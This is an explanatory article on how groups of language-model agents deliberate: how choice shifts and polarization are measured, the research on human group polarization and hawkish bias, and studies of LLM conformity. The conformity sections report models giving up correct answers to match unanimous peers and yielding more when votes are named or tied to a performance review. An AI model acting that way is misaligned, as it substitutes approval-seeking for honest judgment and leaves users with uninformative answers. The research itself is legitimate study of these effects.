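# Internal deliberation among language-model agents and the polarization of group decisions

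## How a group of language models deliberates and how its shifts are measured

In language-model deliberation, several instances of a language model exchange messages about a question before giving one joint answer. Each instance is an agent with its own instructions and memory. Agents that deliberate internally and present a single decision to the outside world form a composite AI system. Developers build such systems so that the agents catch one another's errors, and some researchers use them to simulate public deliberation. The group's decision can differ from what any member would have chosen alone, a possibility that social psychologists have studied in human groups since the early 1960s.

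Suppose that such a system acts for one side of a dispute and must either accept the other side's settlement offer or escalate. Five agents each rate the choice from 1 (settle) to 7 (escalate) and then exchange messages, and a rule turns their five ratings into one action. If a single copy of the model would have settled but the five together escalate, the cause could be the roles the designer gave the agents, the messages they sent, the extra rounds of reasoning, or the rule that combined their ratings. An experiment that varies all of these at once cannot show which one caused the difference.

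### The parts of a protocol

A protocol begins with each agent reading the case and giving an opening rating before it receives any messages. Experimenters need these ratings to tell whether the group moved. Designers can let agents form their own opening positions or assign them, and how these positions enter the debate affects how much agents move. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, put groups of six agents with the personas of Korean citizens through debates on policy questions. When the starting position was not stated, about half of the agents changed sides within three rounds. Restating it in one line sharply reduced the movement.

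Studies also differ in who sees whose messages, and when. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, use simultaneous exchange: three copies of one model answer, and in each later round every copy receives its own previous response and those of the others. Jang's agents speak in turn, in random order, each adding to a shared transcript, and *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for five agents and two rounds. With turn-taking, an agent that speaks first and calls for escalation can influence four others before they have spoken in that round, an advantage no agent has in simultaneous exchange. Messages may carry only a rating, or also the reasons for it. Researchers can also collect agents' views outside the messages. Jang and colleagues asked each agent for its position in a private survey, before the debate and after every round, and never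 fed the answers back into the conversation.

A deliberating group also needs a rule for when to stop. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, object to the common practice of fixing the number of rounds. Their groups of three models needed an average of 2.0 rounds to converge on simple word problems and 4.1 on competition mathematics, so any fixed limit is too long for some questions and too short for others. Stopping at the first majority is also unreliable, because further discussion can change the majority. In their example, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, but after one exchange of reasoning they answer 13, 17 and 13. They propose waiting until enough agents agree and the agreement has lasted for a set number of rounds. In the settlement case, the equivalent mistake would be to escalate on a three-to-two majority that one more round would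 have reversed.

The remaining part of the protocol is the decision rule, which turns the members' views into one choice, such as by majority, unanimity, the median rating or a chair's ruling. A complete protocol also specifies the default outcome, which is what happens if the group makes no decision. Designers can easily overlook this default. For example, if the settlement offer expires at midnight, making no decision amounts to refusing it.

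### Telling one kind of movement from another

The basic measure is the choice shift, which is the group's decision minus the average of its members' opening views. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, use the members' average view after the discussion instead of the group's decision. The two versions are equal when all members end on the same number, but they can differ when the group decides by a voting rule.

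Suppose the five agents open at 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 and end at 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6. Their mean rises from 5.0 to 5.8, a shift of +0.8. Because the group leaned toward escalation before any agent sent a message, this is group polarization, which means movement after discussion further in the direction the group already leaned. A group whose mean fell from 5.0 to 4.4 would show a choice shift without polarization. If groups on both sides of the scale moved inward like this, the pattern would be convergence to the centre. Directional drift is movement toward one fixed end of the scale, whatever the group's opening lean.

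The trouble is that the group in the example fits both polarization and drift. It moved toward escalation, and it also happened to lean that way. A straight line fitted across many groups separates the two:

shift = a + b × (opening mean − midpoint)

Here a is the shift of a group that opens at the midpoint, and b is the additional shift for each point of opening lean. A positive b means polarization, a negative b means convergence to the centre, and a nonzero a means drift. For the group above, the equation is 0.8 = a + b × 1, and any a and b that add up to 0.8 satisfy it. Separating a from b requires a second group that leans the other way, such as one that opens at the mirror image, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2, with a mean of 3.0. The second group's final mean then determines both values.

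| Closing mean of the second group | Its shift | a | b | Pattern across the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Group polarization |
| 3.8 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Drift toward escalation |
| 3.2 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Polarization and drift together |
| 5.8 | +2.8 | 1.8 | −1.0 | Both groups end at the same point |

When b is below 0, groups move toward a common point, the midpoint minus a/b, which is the midpoint itself only if a is 0. In the case where both groups end at 5.8, that point is 4 + 1.8. Something similar happens in practice. Jang and colleagues found that, on six of seven questions, groups ended close together whether they had started all on one side, evenly split or all on the other. An experimenter who had run only groups with a mild lean toward that common endpoint would have seen them move further from the midpoint and reported polarization.

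Estimating the line from real data takes many groups on both sides of the midpoint, although two would be enough in theory. The estimate also has to account for the ends of the scale, where a group that opens at 6.5 can rise only half a point. The opening mean enters the equation twice, as the lean and as the value subtracted to get the shift, so a group whose opening ratings were high by chance will appear to fall back. This pushes b below 0 even when there is no real convergence. Taking the lean from a separate draw of opening ratings avoids most of this bias.

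Averaging raw shifts cannot replace the line, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports a mean shift of −0.09 scale points for its baseline agents over 24 configurations, with a standard deviation of 0.56. A mean near zero could come from groups that hardly move or from groups that polarize in both directions, if about as many lean one way as the other.

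The line also describes only the mean, which can stay the same while a group splits. Five agents that open at 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 and end at 1, 1, 4, 7 and 7 have a mean of 4 throughout, but they have bipolarized, or split into two opposed camps. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of models of opinion change, that psychologists use "group polarization" to mean a growth in extremeness, which differs from what most political scientists now mean by polarization. One measure of spread in their review is twice the standard deviation divided by the length of the scale. It is 0 at full consensus and 1 when half of a population is at each end. This measure rises from 0.21 to 0.89 in the group that splits, but falls from 0.21 to 0.13 in the group whose mean moved from 5.0 to 5.8, which became both more extreme and more united.

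Extremeness can be measured for the group as a whole or for its individual members, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a review of experiments on people by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives the example of four members at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale centred on zero. Discussion moves the member at −2 to 0 and leaves the others where they were. The group's mean rises from 1.5 to 2.0, so the group has become more extreme, but the members' average distance from zero falls from 2.5 to 2.0, so individually they have become less extreme on average. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) uses the individual measure. Its polarization index is the average absolute stance, which would fall in this example. The index also cannot distinguish a group united at one end of the scale from a group split between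 both ends.

Finally, a shift can appear when no member has changed its view. Openings of 2, 5, 5, 5 and 6 have a mean of 4.6 and a median of 5. A system that acts on the median decides 5, a choice shift of +0.4, even if the agents never communicate. The shift can be split into the members' movement (closing mean minus opening mean) and the rule's contribution (decision minus closing mean), which here are 0 and 0.4. For the group that ended at 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6, a median rule gives a decision of 6 and a total shift of 1.0. The members' movement, whether or not persuasion caused it, accounts for 0.8 of that shift and the rule for 0.2.

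### The two solo comparisons

Agents also change their answers when left alone, so a change during deliberation may not come from the discussion. Two comparisons address different parts of this problem. The solo baseline is the same model's decision on the same question when it works alone. The matched solo control is a single agent that gets as many rounds of reconsideration as the group but has no peers.

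An invented example shows why an experiment needs both a solo baseline and a matched control. Say the model alone rates the settlement case at 4.2. Five agents with assigned roles (a lawyer, a security analyst and so on) open at an average of 5.0 and end at 5.8. Agents with the same roles and the same number of rounds, but no messages from others, end at 5.5. The composite system is 1.6 points more escalatory than the model alone. The roles account for 0.8 of that gap, which was present before the first message. Another 0.5 came from reconsidering the case, and 0.3 came from the peers. An experimenter who had only the solo baseline would attribute the whole 1.6 to discussion. One who had only the matched control would miss the 0.8 from the roles, though it matters just as much to the other party in the dispute.

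Reconsideration can account for a large share of the changes in agents' answers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer multiple-choice questions. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again under separate conditions. They changed 37% of their answers with no information about their peers, 47% when they saw their peers' answers, and 51% when they also saw their peers' reasoning. Without the no-peer condition, all of the 47% would have looked like peer influence. The no-peer rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so a control run on one model can't be used for another. The control also has to use the same revision prompt as the debate, because in a separate test 8.8% of answers changed after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider.

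How much the lone agent does between its first and last answers matters just as much. Jang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, agents took the survey again. In the other, the sealed monologue, each agent wrote a turn every round but saw only its own turns. Taking the survey again changed 16% of answers in the main model but left the groups near their even starting split. In five of six models, the sealed monologues ended almost exactly where the debates did. Research on people shows a partly similar pattern. The experiments that Lamm and colleagues review found no effect from repeating the measurement without discussion, while *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) found evidence that repeatedly stating one's attitude produces part of the polarization. A retest alone is therefore too weak a control, and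 the lone agent should write as many turns as the group member does.

Another possible explanation is that a long prompt makes a model's answers less stable, whatever the prompt contains. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tests this by filling the agent's context with peers' reasoning about unrelated problems.

Peers still matter, because debate and solitary reflection can produce the same mean but very different spreads. Batra and colleagues found that after twelve rounds, 94 to 99% of groups that had disagreed at the start were unanimous if they had debated, against about 36% if their members had only reflected alone.

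### What repeated sampling can and cannot show

A single answer from a model working alone is nearly useless as a baseline, because the same model can answer the same question differently the next time. Hao and colleagues set their agents to temperature 0, which should make output most repeatable, and the five copies still disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions. Sampling the model many times in separate calls gives the distribution of its answers and shows how much two runs differ by chance. It also shows what the result of a vote would have been without discussion.

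The rate at which a group's decision matches the underlying model's answer means little unless the experimenter also knows how often the model gives the same answer twice. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compares the final majority of a discussing group with the answer of the underlying model and finds that they match in roughly 65 to 76% of cases. Deliberation may not explain all the mismatches, because identical calls to one model can also produce different answers. In a test by Hao and colleagues, they disagreed in 22.4% of pairs. The two studies used different models and questions, so this figure can't simply be subtracted from the mismatch rate.

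Repeated sampling cannot supply independent opinions, because even copies that have never communicated share their training and tend to make the same mistakes. Batra and colleagues express this as a number of effective voters. For three agents the number is 3 / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right, so it falls from three at ρ = 0 to one at ρ = 1. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, there were 1.70 to 2.10 effective voters after twelve rounds of solitary reflection and 1.02 to 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate. Giving the agents personas does not restore the missing variety. In Jang's survey, two agents with the same sex, age group, education and region picked the identical pair of policy options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two human respondents matched in the same way.

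Rerunning one case is not a substitute for running many cases. A hundred runs of the settlement question would show how the system handles that question, but nearly all the groups would start with about the same lean. Without variation in the lean, no number of runs can separate a from b.

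## What discussion does to human groups

Discussion tends to polarize groups, moving them further in the direction their members already lean. In the 1960s, social psychologists believed for several years that discussion makes people take more risk, because people already leaned toward risk in nearly all the cases they tested. The mistake became clear only with cases where people leaned toward caution, which discussion made them more cautious about.

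### From the risky shift to group polarization

James Stoner began this line of research with his 1961 master's thesis at MIT, *A Comparison of Individual and Group Decisions Involving Risk*. He used choice dilemmas, which are short stories about a person who must choose between a safe option and a riskier one with a better payoff. In one, an electrical engineer can keep a secure job on a modest salary or join a new company that may fail. The participant gives the lowest chance of success at which the engineer should take the new job: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10, or never. A lower number means a greater willingness to take risks. Stoner had management students answer twelve dilemmas alone and then discuss each one in a group until they all agreed. On most dilemmas, the groups accepted lower odds than their members had on average when alone. This became known as the risky shift.

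Group polarization surprised people because earlier work suggested that groups pull their members toward the middle. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, contrasts it with Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s, in which people judged how far a point of light moved and their estimates converged toward the middle when they answered in a group. Sherif's participants did not discuss their estimates or try to reach a consensus.

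One early explanation was that a group spreads responsibility, so each member feels less accountable for a bad outcome. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology* lists this among the theories that dominated the early research. Spread responsibility can explain a shift toward risk but does not obviously explain a shift toward caution, and researchers soon found cautious shifts. When groups discussed whether a couple with sharp disagreements should marry, they tended to demand better odds than their members had demanded alone. In 1968 Stoner published new dilemmas in which widely held values favoured the safe option, and his groups became more cautious on these. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*, replications supported Stoner's basic finding, and later work overturned only the idea that groups always become riskier.

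Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni linked the two shifts in 1969, using questions that had nothing to do with risk. They asked French secondary-school students to rate statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, first privately, then as a group that had to agree, and then privately again. The students' initially favourable view of de Gaulle became more favourable, and their initially unfavourable view of Americans became more unfavourable. In the line for choice shifts, the early experiments seemed to show a nonzero a, a drift toward risk. Once researchers had cases on both sides of the midpoint, the pattern looked like a positive b.

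Moscovici and Zavalloni also thought that groups polarize on questions their members care about. An EBSCO research guide uses this to reconcile their result with Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people matched the lengths of lines and had little reason to feel committed to an answer. Later experiments found the effect in other kinds of judgment. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* covers eleven of them, mostly run in West Germany, on risk taking, estimates of probability and negotiating positions.

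### Three explanations

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur attributed polarization to the arguments that members hear from one another. On any question, each person thinks of only some of the possible arguments. If most of the possible arguments favour risk, most members will lean toward risk before they meet. Discussion then gives each of them arguments they had not thought of, and most of these favour risk too.

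In an invented example, there are ten arguments about a dispute, seven for escalating and three for settling, and each of five people thinks of three at random. On average, a person starts with 2.1 arguments for escalating and 0.9 for settling, a balance of 1.2 in favour of escalating. After they share all their arguments, each person has an average of 5.8 for escalating and 2.5 for settling, a balance of 3.3. But the expected share of arguments that favour escalating stays at 70%. So pooling arguments makes people more extreme only if they respond to the size of the balance. People who respond to the share would not move on average. The arguments also have to be new to the listener. If all five people had thought of the same three, talking would not change anyone's balance.

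The rival explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves as somewhat better than average on whatever quality their group values, such as boldness or prudence. If the group values boldness, someone answering alone can assume that their position is bolder than most. When they find in the group that others are just as bold, they take a bolder position to be above average again. Learning the others' positions is enough to cause this shift, even if no one offers a reason.

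One way to test that difference is to let people see each other's positions without hearing any arguments. Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt did this in 1967 and found a risky shift, though a smaller one than full discussion produced. This looked like evidence for comparison. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in 1975 that people who learn that others chose differently may start thinking of reasons why. They told participants what others had chosen, then had some write about the same dilemma and others write about a different one. Only those who wrote about the same dilemma, and so had a chance to think about it, shifted. If they are right, people who see only others' positions shift partly because they come up with arguments themselves.

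Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that social comparison and persuasive arguments both contribute, with comparison motivating people to shift and arguments making the shift easier. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur argued that arguments alone are an adequate explanation. Daniel Isenberg found support for both processes in a 1986 meta-analysis of 33 tests, with an average correlation of about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison. These correlations measure how strongly shifts depended on each process in experiments designed to detect it. They do not measure the size of a typical shift or the fraction of a shift that arguments cause in an ordinary meeting.

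The two explanations make opposite predictions about a group that starts out divided into two camps of similar size. If people compare themselves mainly with their own side, each camp should become more extreme and the gap should widen. If people respond to arguments, each camp will hear arguments it had not considered, and the gap should narrow. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, Vinokur and Burnstein report two experiments in which they created such groups with 455 undergraduates. The gap narrowed a great deal. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was small compared with the narrowing.

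This result counts against the version of social comparison in which camps move apart. It is weaker evidence that arguments closed the gap, because people who move toward the group's average would also close it. But averaging alone would not change the group's mean, which shifted in these experiments. The experiments also show that members of a divided group can end up much closer together while the group's average becomes slightly more extreme, so "groups polarize" does not necessarily mean that members move apart.

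The third explanation requires no change of mind. James Davis's theory of social decision schemes, published in 1973, treats a group as a procedure that converts a set of individual preferences into one choice. It starts with the probability of each possible split of opinion among the members, written as a row of numbers π. A matrix D then gives, for each split, the probability that the group will choose each option. Multiplying them gives the probabilities of the group's decisions:

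P = πD

Five members choosing between two options can split in six ways, from 5–0 to 0–5. Suppose that each member independently has a 60% chance of preferring to escalate. If the larger side always wins, D contains a 1 for escalation whenever at least three members favour it, and the group has a 68% chance of escalating. With the same members but a matrix in which the group's chance of escalating equals the fraction who favour it, the overall probability is 60%.

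The same thing can happen on a graded scale such as Stoner's. Suppose the lowest odds of success that five members would accept are 3, 3, 3, 5 and 9 in 10. Their average is 4.6, but a group that adopts its majority position decides on 3, which is a risky shift of 1.6. A majority rule will regularly produce risky shifts when most members lean toward risk and a few are very cautious, and cautious shifts when the outliers are on the risky side.

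Two facts show that the rule cannot fully explain polarization in human groups. Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem (1962) asked participants for their private answers after the group had decided and found that these had shifted too, which a voting rule alone would not cause. Macmillan also notes that groups sometimes reach decisions more extreme than any member's initial rating. A majority rule always picks a position that some member holds, and an average, even a weighted one, always lies within the range of the members' positions. So if a group's decision falls outside its members' initial range, some of them must have changed their positions.

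The table sets out what each process would do if it operated alone.

| Situation | New arguments | Social comparison | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members see positions without reasons | Little movement, unless they think of reasons themselves | Members move further in the shared direction | Private views stay put |
| Members hear reasons but cannot tell who holds which position | Members move toward the side with more new arguments | Little movement | Private views stay put |
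| The group starts as two equal camps | The camps move closer | The camps move apart | Private views stay put, and the outcome depends on the rule |
| The designer changes the rule after discussion | Private views are unaffected | Private views are unaffected | The decision can change |

Repetition also contributes to polarization. Brauer and colleagues separately varied how often each group member talked about an issue and how often that member heard others talk about it. Repeating one's own view had a stronger effect in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments and worked them into their own, so some of the apparent effect of new arguments may come from repeating old ones.

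### Whether groups correct hawkish biases

Choice dilemmas mostly concern one person's career or private life, and the students who discussed them had nothing at stake. Disputes between states are closer to the choice between settling and escalating. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, argue that many common errors of judgment push decision makers toward conflict. Overconfidence, for example, makes both war and deadlocked negotiations more likely, because each side overestimates its position. Loss aversion makes people unwilling to give up what they already hold, even in an exchange that is objectively fair.

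The question for group decisions is whether a committee removes such errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues tested this with three large group experiments in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), each of which concerned a bias that researchers had already linked to hawkish choices:

- Risk seeking in losses is the tendency to gamble when every option looks like a loss. A person might refuse a certain loss of 40 and take an even chance of losing 100 or nothing, although the gamble costs 50 on average. In a dispute, the certain loss is the settlement and the gamble is to fight on, which is why Kahneman and Renshon connect this bias with reluctance to settle.
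- The intentionality bias is the tendency to assume that someone who caused harm meant to cause it. A government with this bias may treat an accident or a side effect as an attack.
- Reactive devaluation means thinking less of a proposal because the other side made it. In a 2002 study by Ifat Maoz and colleagues, Israeli participants rated a peace proposal lower when they believed that Palestinians had written it.

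Kertzer and colleagues compared individuals with hierarchical groups, in which one member has more authority than the others, and horizontal groups, in which members decide as equals. Groups were just as susceptible to the biases as individuals, and neither group structure significantly reduced them. More diverse groups showed about as much bias as more homogeneous ones and had a marginally higher risk of dissension.

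In the Harvard Gazette interview *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer went a little further, saying that people may become more inclined to take risks in the face of loss when they decide together, and that groups seem to make worse decisions in some contexts. Co-author Carly Wayne presented the work as a challenge to the idea that groups are a panacea for bad decisions. The published summary supports the more cautious claim that groups did not reliably help. Kertzer's suggestion about losses concerns one of the three biases.

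It would be easy to conclude from these experiments that groups are no more hawkish than individuals. But a bias of this kind is a difference between answers to two versions of a case, such as the same offer attributed to an ally and to an adversary. It isn't a level of hawkishness. Take the line for choice shifts and suppose that the same a and b apply to both versions. The closing mean for each version is its opening mean, plus a, plus b times its distance from the midpoint. Subtracting one version from the other removes both a and the midpoint:

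closing difference = (1 + b) × opening difference

If groups are as biased as individuals, b must be close to zero, because strong polarization would have made the bias larger and strong convergence would have made it smaller. But a could have any value. If discussion made every group two points more hawkish in both versions, the measured bias would not change. These results are therefore evidence against strong polarization in these cases, but they do not show whether discussion pushes groups toward conflict in general.

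Decision rules complicate the comparison further. Suppose 60% of individuals choose the gamble when the case describes losses and 40% when it describes gains, a bias of 20 percentage points. In groups of five that decide by majority vote, the figures become 68% and 32%, and the bias grows to about 37 points. If the individual figures are 90% and 70%, the group figures are 99% and 84%, and the bias shrinks from 20 points to about 15. Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer argued in *Bias in Judgment* (1996) that whether a group is more biased than its members depends on the strength of the individual bias and on how the group combines opinions. A finding that groups are about as biased as individuals is therefore specific to the tasks and procedures that produced it.

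Diversity did not help either, and one likely reason is that the biases are widely shared. Averaging opinions removes errors that point in different directions but not an error that everyone makes, so diversity reduces a bias only when group members differ in that bias. If each of five people underrates an adversary's offer by one point, their average also underrates it by one point, however different they are in other ways.

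### Advisers and presidents

When people do differ in how favourably they view the use of force, these differences seem to affect decisions. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, examined the records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They tested whether policy follows the leader's views alone, follows the advisers' views as well, or has no predictable relation to either.

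The researchers needed to measure how hawkish 1,134 people were without inferring it from the policies those people supported, so they used Cold War surveys of American foreign policy elites. The surveys included fifteen questions about the use of force, such as whether the United States had done too little in Vietnam, and recorded each respondent's background. The researchers trained a model to predict hawkishness from characteristics such as military service, education and party, then applied it to the people in the meetings. They also adjusted for the two parties having switched positions on foreign policy during the period.

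The meetings involved real deliberation. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' contributions asked for information, ideas or recommendations, and 64% of the meetings included some form of debate. Advisers' statements fitted their estimated dispositions, with hawks talking more about threats and violence. The most hawkish speaker in an administration devoted a smaller share of their words to diplomacy than the least hawkish, and the difference was about 73% of the average share. In another sample, advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict.

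The researchers then looked at 950 decisions about adversaries. Of these, 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative. Meetings with more hawkish advisers produced more conflictual decisions, even after accounting for the president's disposition. Some analyses compare meetings within the same administration, so hawkish presidents' tendency to appoint hawkish advisers cannot explain the whole pattern.

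The evidence is observational because nobody assigned advisers to meetings at random. Presidents decide whom to invite, and they may call in the generals when they are already considering force. The researchers used control variables and further tests to address this. Their measure also reflects what people with a certain background tend to believe, so it can be wrong about an individual whose views differ. The records contain no private ratings from before the discussion, so they cannot show a choice shift. An advisory group might influence the president simply because its average member is hawkish, even if the meeting causes no polarization.

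Together with the experiments on bias, this suggests that who is in the group may matter more than the fact that it is a group. The president makes the final decision in these meetings, as a chair does in a composite AI system, but the advisers' leanings still appear in the result. Jost and colleagues argue that an adviser's office does not fully explain those leanings. Chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, the president's senior military advisers, were generally more hawkish than secretaries of state, but secretaries of state differed considerably among themselves.

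### Predictions for agents

None of these experiments involved language models, so they only support predictions about agents. The safest prediction concerns the decision rule. Davis's equation makes no psychological assumptions, so if each agent has a 60% chance of favoring escalation, a majority vote will have a 68% chance of choosing it, just as it would among people, provided that the agents' initial views vary independently. If those views are strongly correlated, the group's probability stays closer to the individual one.

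The argument mechanism should apply to any agent whose answer depends on the reasons in its prompt, and its effect should be stronger when the agents have more new information or arguments to share. Five copies of one model with the same case file will tend to produce similar arguments, as in the invented case where everyone starts with the same three, so this mechanism should shift them little. Five agents with different documents, or with roles that focus them on different parts of the case, should shift more, in the direction that most of the unshared material favours. An experimenter could test this by holding the opening ratings constant and varying only how much the agents' information overlaps.

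Repetition may also matter, because an agent's earlier statements usually remain in the text it reads before its next turn. If so, an agent that has to restate its position every round should become more extreme even without peers, and a matched solo control would detect this effect.

The effect of social comparison on agents is harder to predict. In people, it depends on wanting to look good beside others, and an agent with no reputation or emotions has nothing to gain from taking the boldest position. On that reasoning, showing agents their peers' ratings without reasons should never push them beyond the most extreme rating they see. But language models learn from text by people who do care about their standing, and they might reproduce the behaviour without the motive. Hao and colleagues found that agents changed more answers when they saw their peers' answers, which suggests that positions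 alone have some effect. However, agents that switch to their peers' answer may only be conforming. Evidence of social comparison would require agents to move past their peers in the direction the group already leans.

The responsibility explanation is the least useful here because it relies on members feeling less accountable when others share the decision. A designer could still test something like it by telling each agent in its instructions either that it alone will answer for the outcome or that the committee will, and then measuring whether the ratings change.

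## How agents yield to their peers

An agent that sees its peers' answers often changes its own to match. Researchers usually study this with versions of an experiment that Solomon Asch ran on people in the 1950s, and models move toward the majority in most of these tests. It is less clear how much of this movement depends on peers, because a line of text attributed to no one can have nearly the same effect.

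### From Asch's lines to prompts

Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others had the same length. Everyone in the room except one participant was working for him, and on most trials these confederates all gave the same wrong answer before the participant replied. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), 74% of participants gave at least one wrong answer, and the overall error rate was around 32%. The error rate was under 0.7% among 37 people who wrote their answers down without hearing anyone else's. The effect reached full strength with three confederates and was no larger with fifteen.

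When researchers test a language model for conformity, its peers are usually just scripted text. The model answers a question alone, then gets the same question again with several lines in which other participants all give the same wrong answer. Some researchers count every right answer that becomes wrong as conformity, while others count only switches to the answer the peers gave. In an early test, *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, fell significantly when the participants were unanimous. When they gave varied answers, adding more participants made little difference. The participants' agreement therefore lowered accuracy, not the mere presence of a conversation in the prompt.

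### Evidence or approval

In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people go along with a group. Under informational influence, they treat others' answers as evidence about what is right. Under normative influence, they agree to be accepted or to avoid conflict, whatever they believe. In a composite AI system, an agent that weighs its peers' answers as evidence has little reason to follow four copies of itself that read the same file. An agent that agrees for the sake of agreeing would follow them anyway, so its vote would carry no information.

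Informational and normative conformity are hard to tell apart when a question has a correct answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether a group of twenty should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no correct answer. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that other participants preferred the other. One sentence varied, describing the ballot either as secret or as named, with every vote visible to the group. The peers' opinions provided the same evidence in both versions, so any difference in the model's votes comes from their visibility. The researchers ran each condition 120 times and swapped the fruits to cancel out any general preference for one of them.

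Four of the six models followed their peers more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, barely responded to the named ballot but conformed much more when also told that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama-3.1-8B did not respond to any of the conditions. In a test of informational influence, five of the six models conformed more when told that the peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting.

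This is good evidence that models behave as if approval mattered, though they may only be reproducing what people write about workplaces. The test also makes yielding easy, because the model's only reason to prefer an apple is that the prompt assigned it that preference. An agent that had reasoned its way to a settlement might hold it more firmly.

Bito and colleagues also measured how the named-ballot sentence changed Llama-3.1-70B's internal activations and compared this with the change from the sentence about the peers' knowledge. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. This is consistent with the two sentences working through separate mechanisms, but sentences with different meanings would probably change the activations differently anyway.

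### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, and ran eleven models on it. Each model first answered alone. It then answered after six other agents, under four protocols:

- In Correct Guidance, all six peers give the right answer.
- In Wrong Guidance, all six give the same wrong answer, as in Asch's experiment.
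- In Trust, the peers are right in several earlier rounds and wrong in the last one.
- In Doubt, the peers are wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last one.

For the last three protocols, the conformity rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly alone but incorrectly under the protocol. These are the rates for the largest model in each of five series:

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
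|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Weng and colleagues also varied the size of the majority. In the Doubt protocol, Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six agents to three. The peers in this protocol were wrong earlier but finish on the right answer, so the rate measures how often the model distrusts them and answers wrongly. When the majority shrinks to three, the other three agents were right earlier and are wrong now, so the model no longer faces a uniformly unreliable group. The drop therefore differs from Asch's result, in which fewer opponents exerted less pressure. The protocol closest to Asch's is Wrong Guidance, where the same model gave up only 14.7% of its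 right answers.

The word "conformity" can also mislead because one of the benchmark's measures is the absolute change in accuracy, which counts moving away from peers as conformity too. In the full results, Llama3.1-70B answered 64.1% of the questions correctly alone, 73.7% when all six peers were wrong and 45.4% when all six were right. On balance, it moved away from its peers in both cases.

Within the Qwen2 family, the larger model yielded much less often. Under Wrong Guidance, Qwen2-7B gave up about 95% of its right answers, compared with 28.9% for Qwen2-72B.

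### Closeness and numbers in frontier models

The models in BenchForm date from 2024 or earlier. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. They asked each model the same few questions hundreds of times to see how peers changed the distribution of its answers.

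Each model first filled in the blank in ten sentences, such as one describing "the ______ destruction of the rainforest", 100 times each without any options. GPT-6 Luna wrote "relentless" most often for the rainforest sentence. The researchers then gave the model a four-option question that paired the word it had written most often with another word. The other word was either one the model had also written in at least 5% of trials or one it had never written, whose meaning was near to the first word's, moderately close to it or far from it. The model answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all chosen the word of the pair that it picked less often alone.

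Ten participants raised the share of trials in which the model chose their word by an average of 49 percentage points if the model sometimes wrote that word anyway. The rise was 30 points for a near word the model had never written, 24 for a moderately close one and zero for a far one. The number of participants mattered less. A single participant moved the model 22 points toward a word it sometimes wrote, more than ten participants moved it toward a far word. Going from five participants to ten changed the average shift by less than 3 points. The shift also varied widely between models. For words they already used, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash with ten participants.

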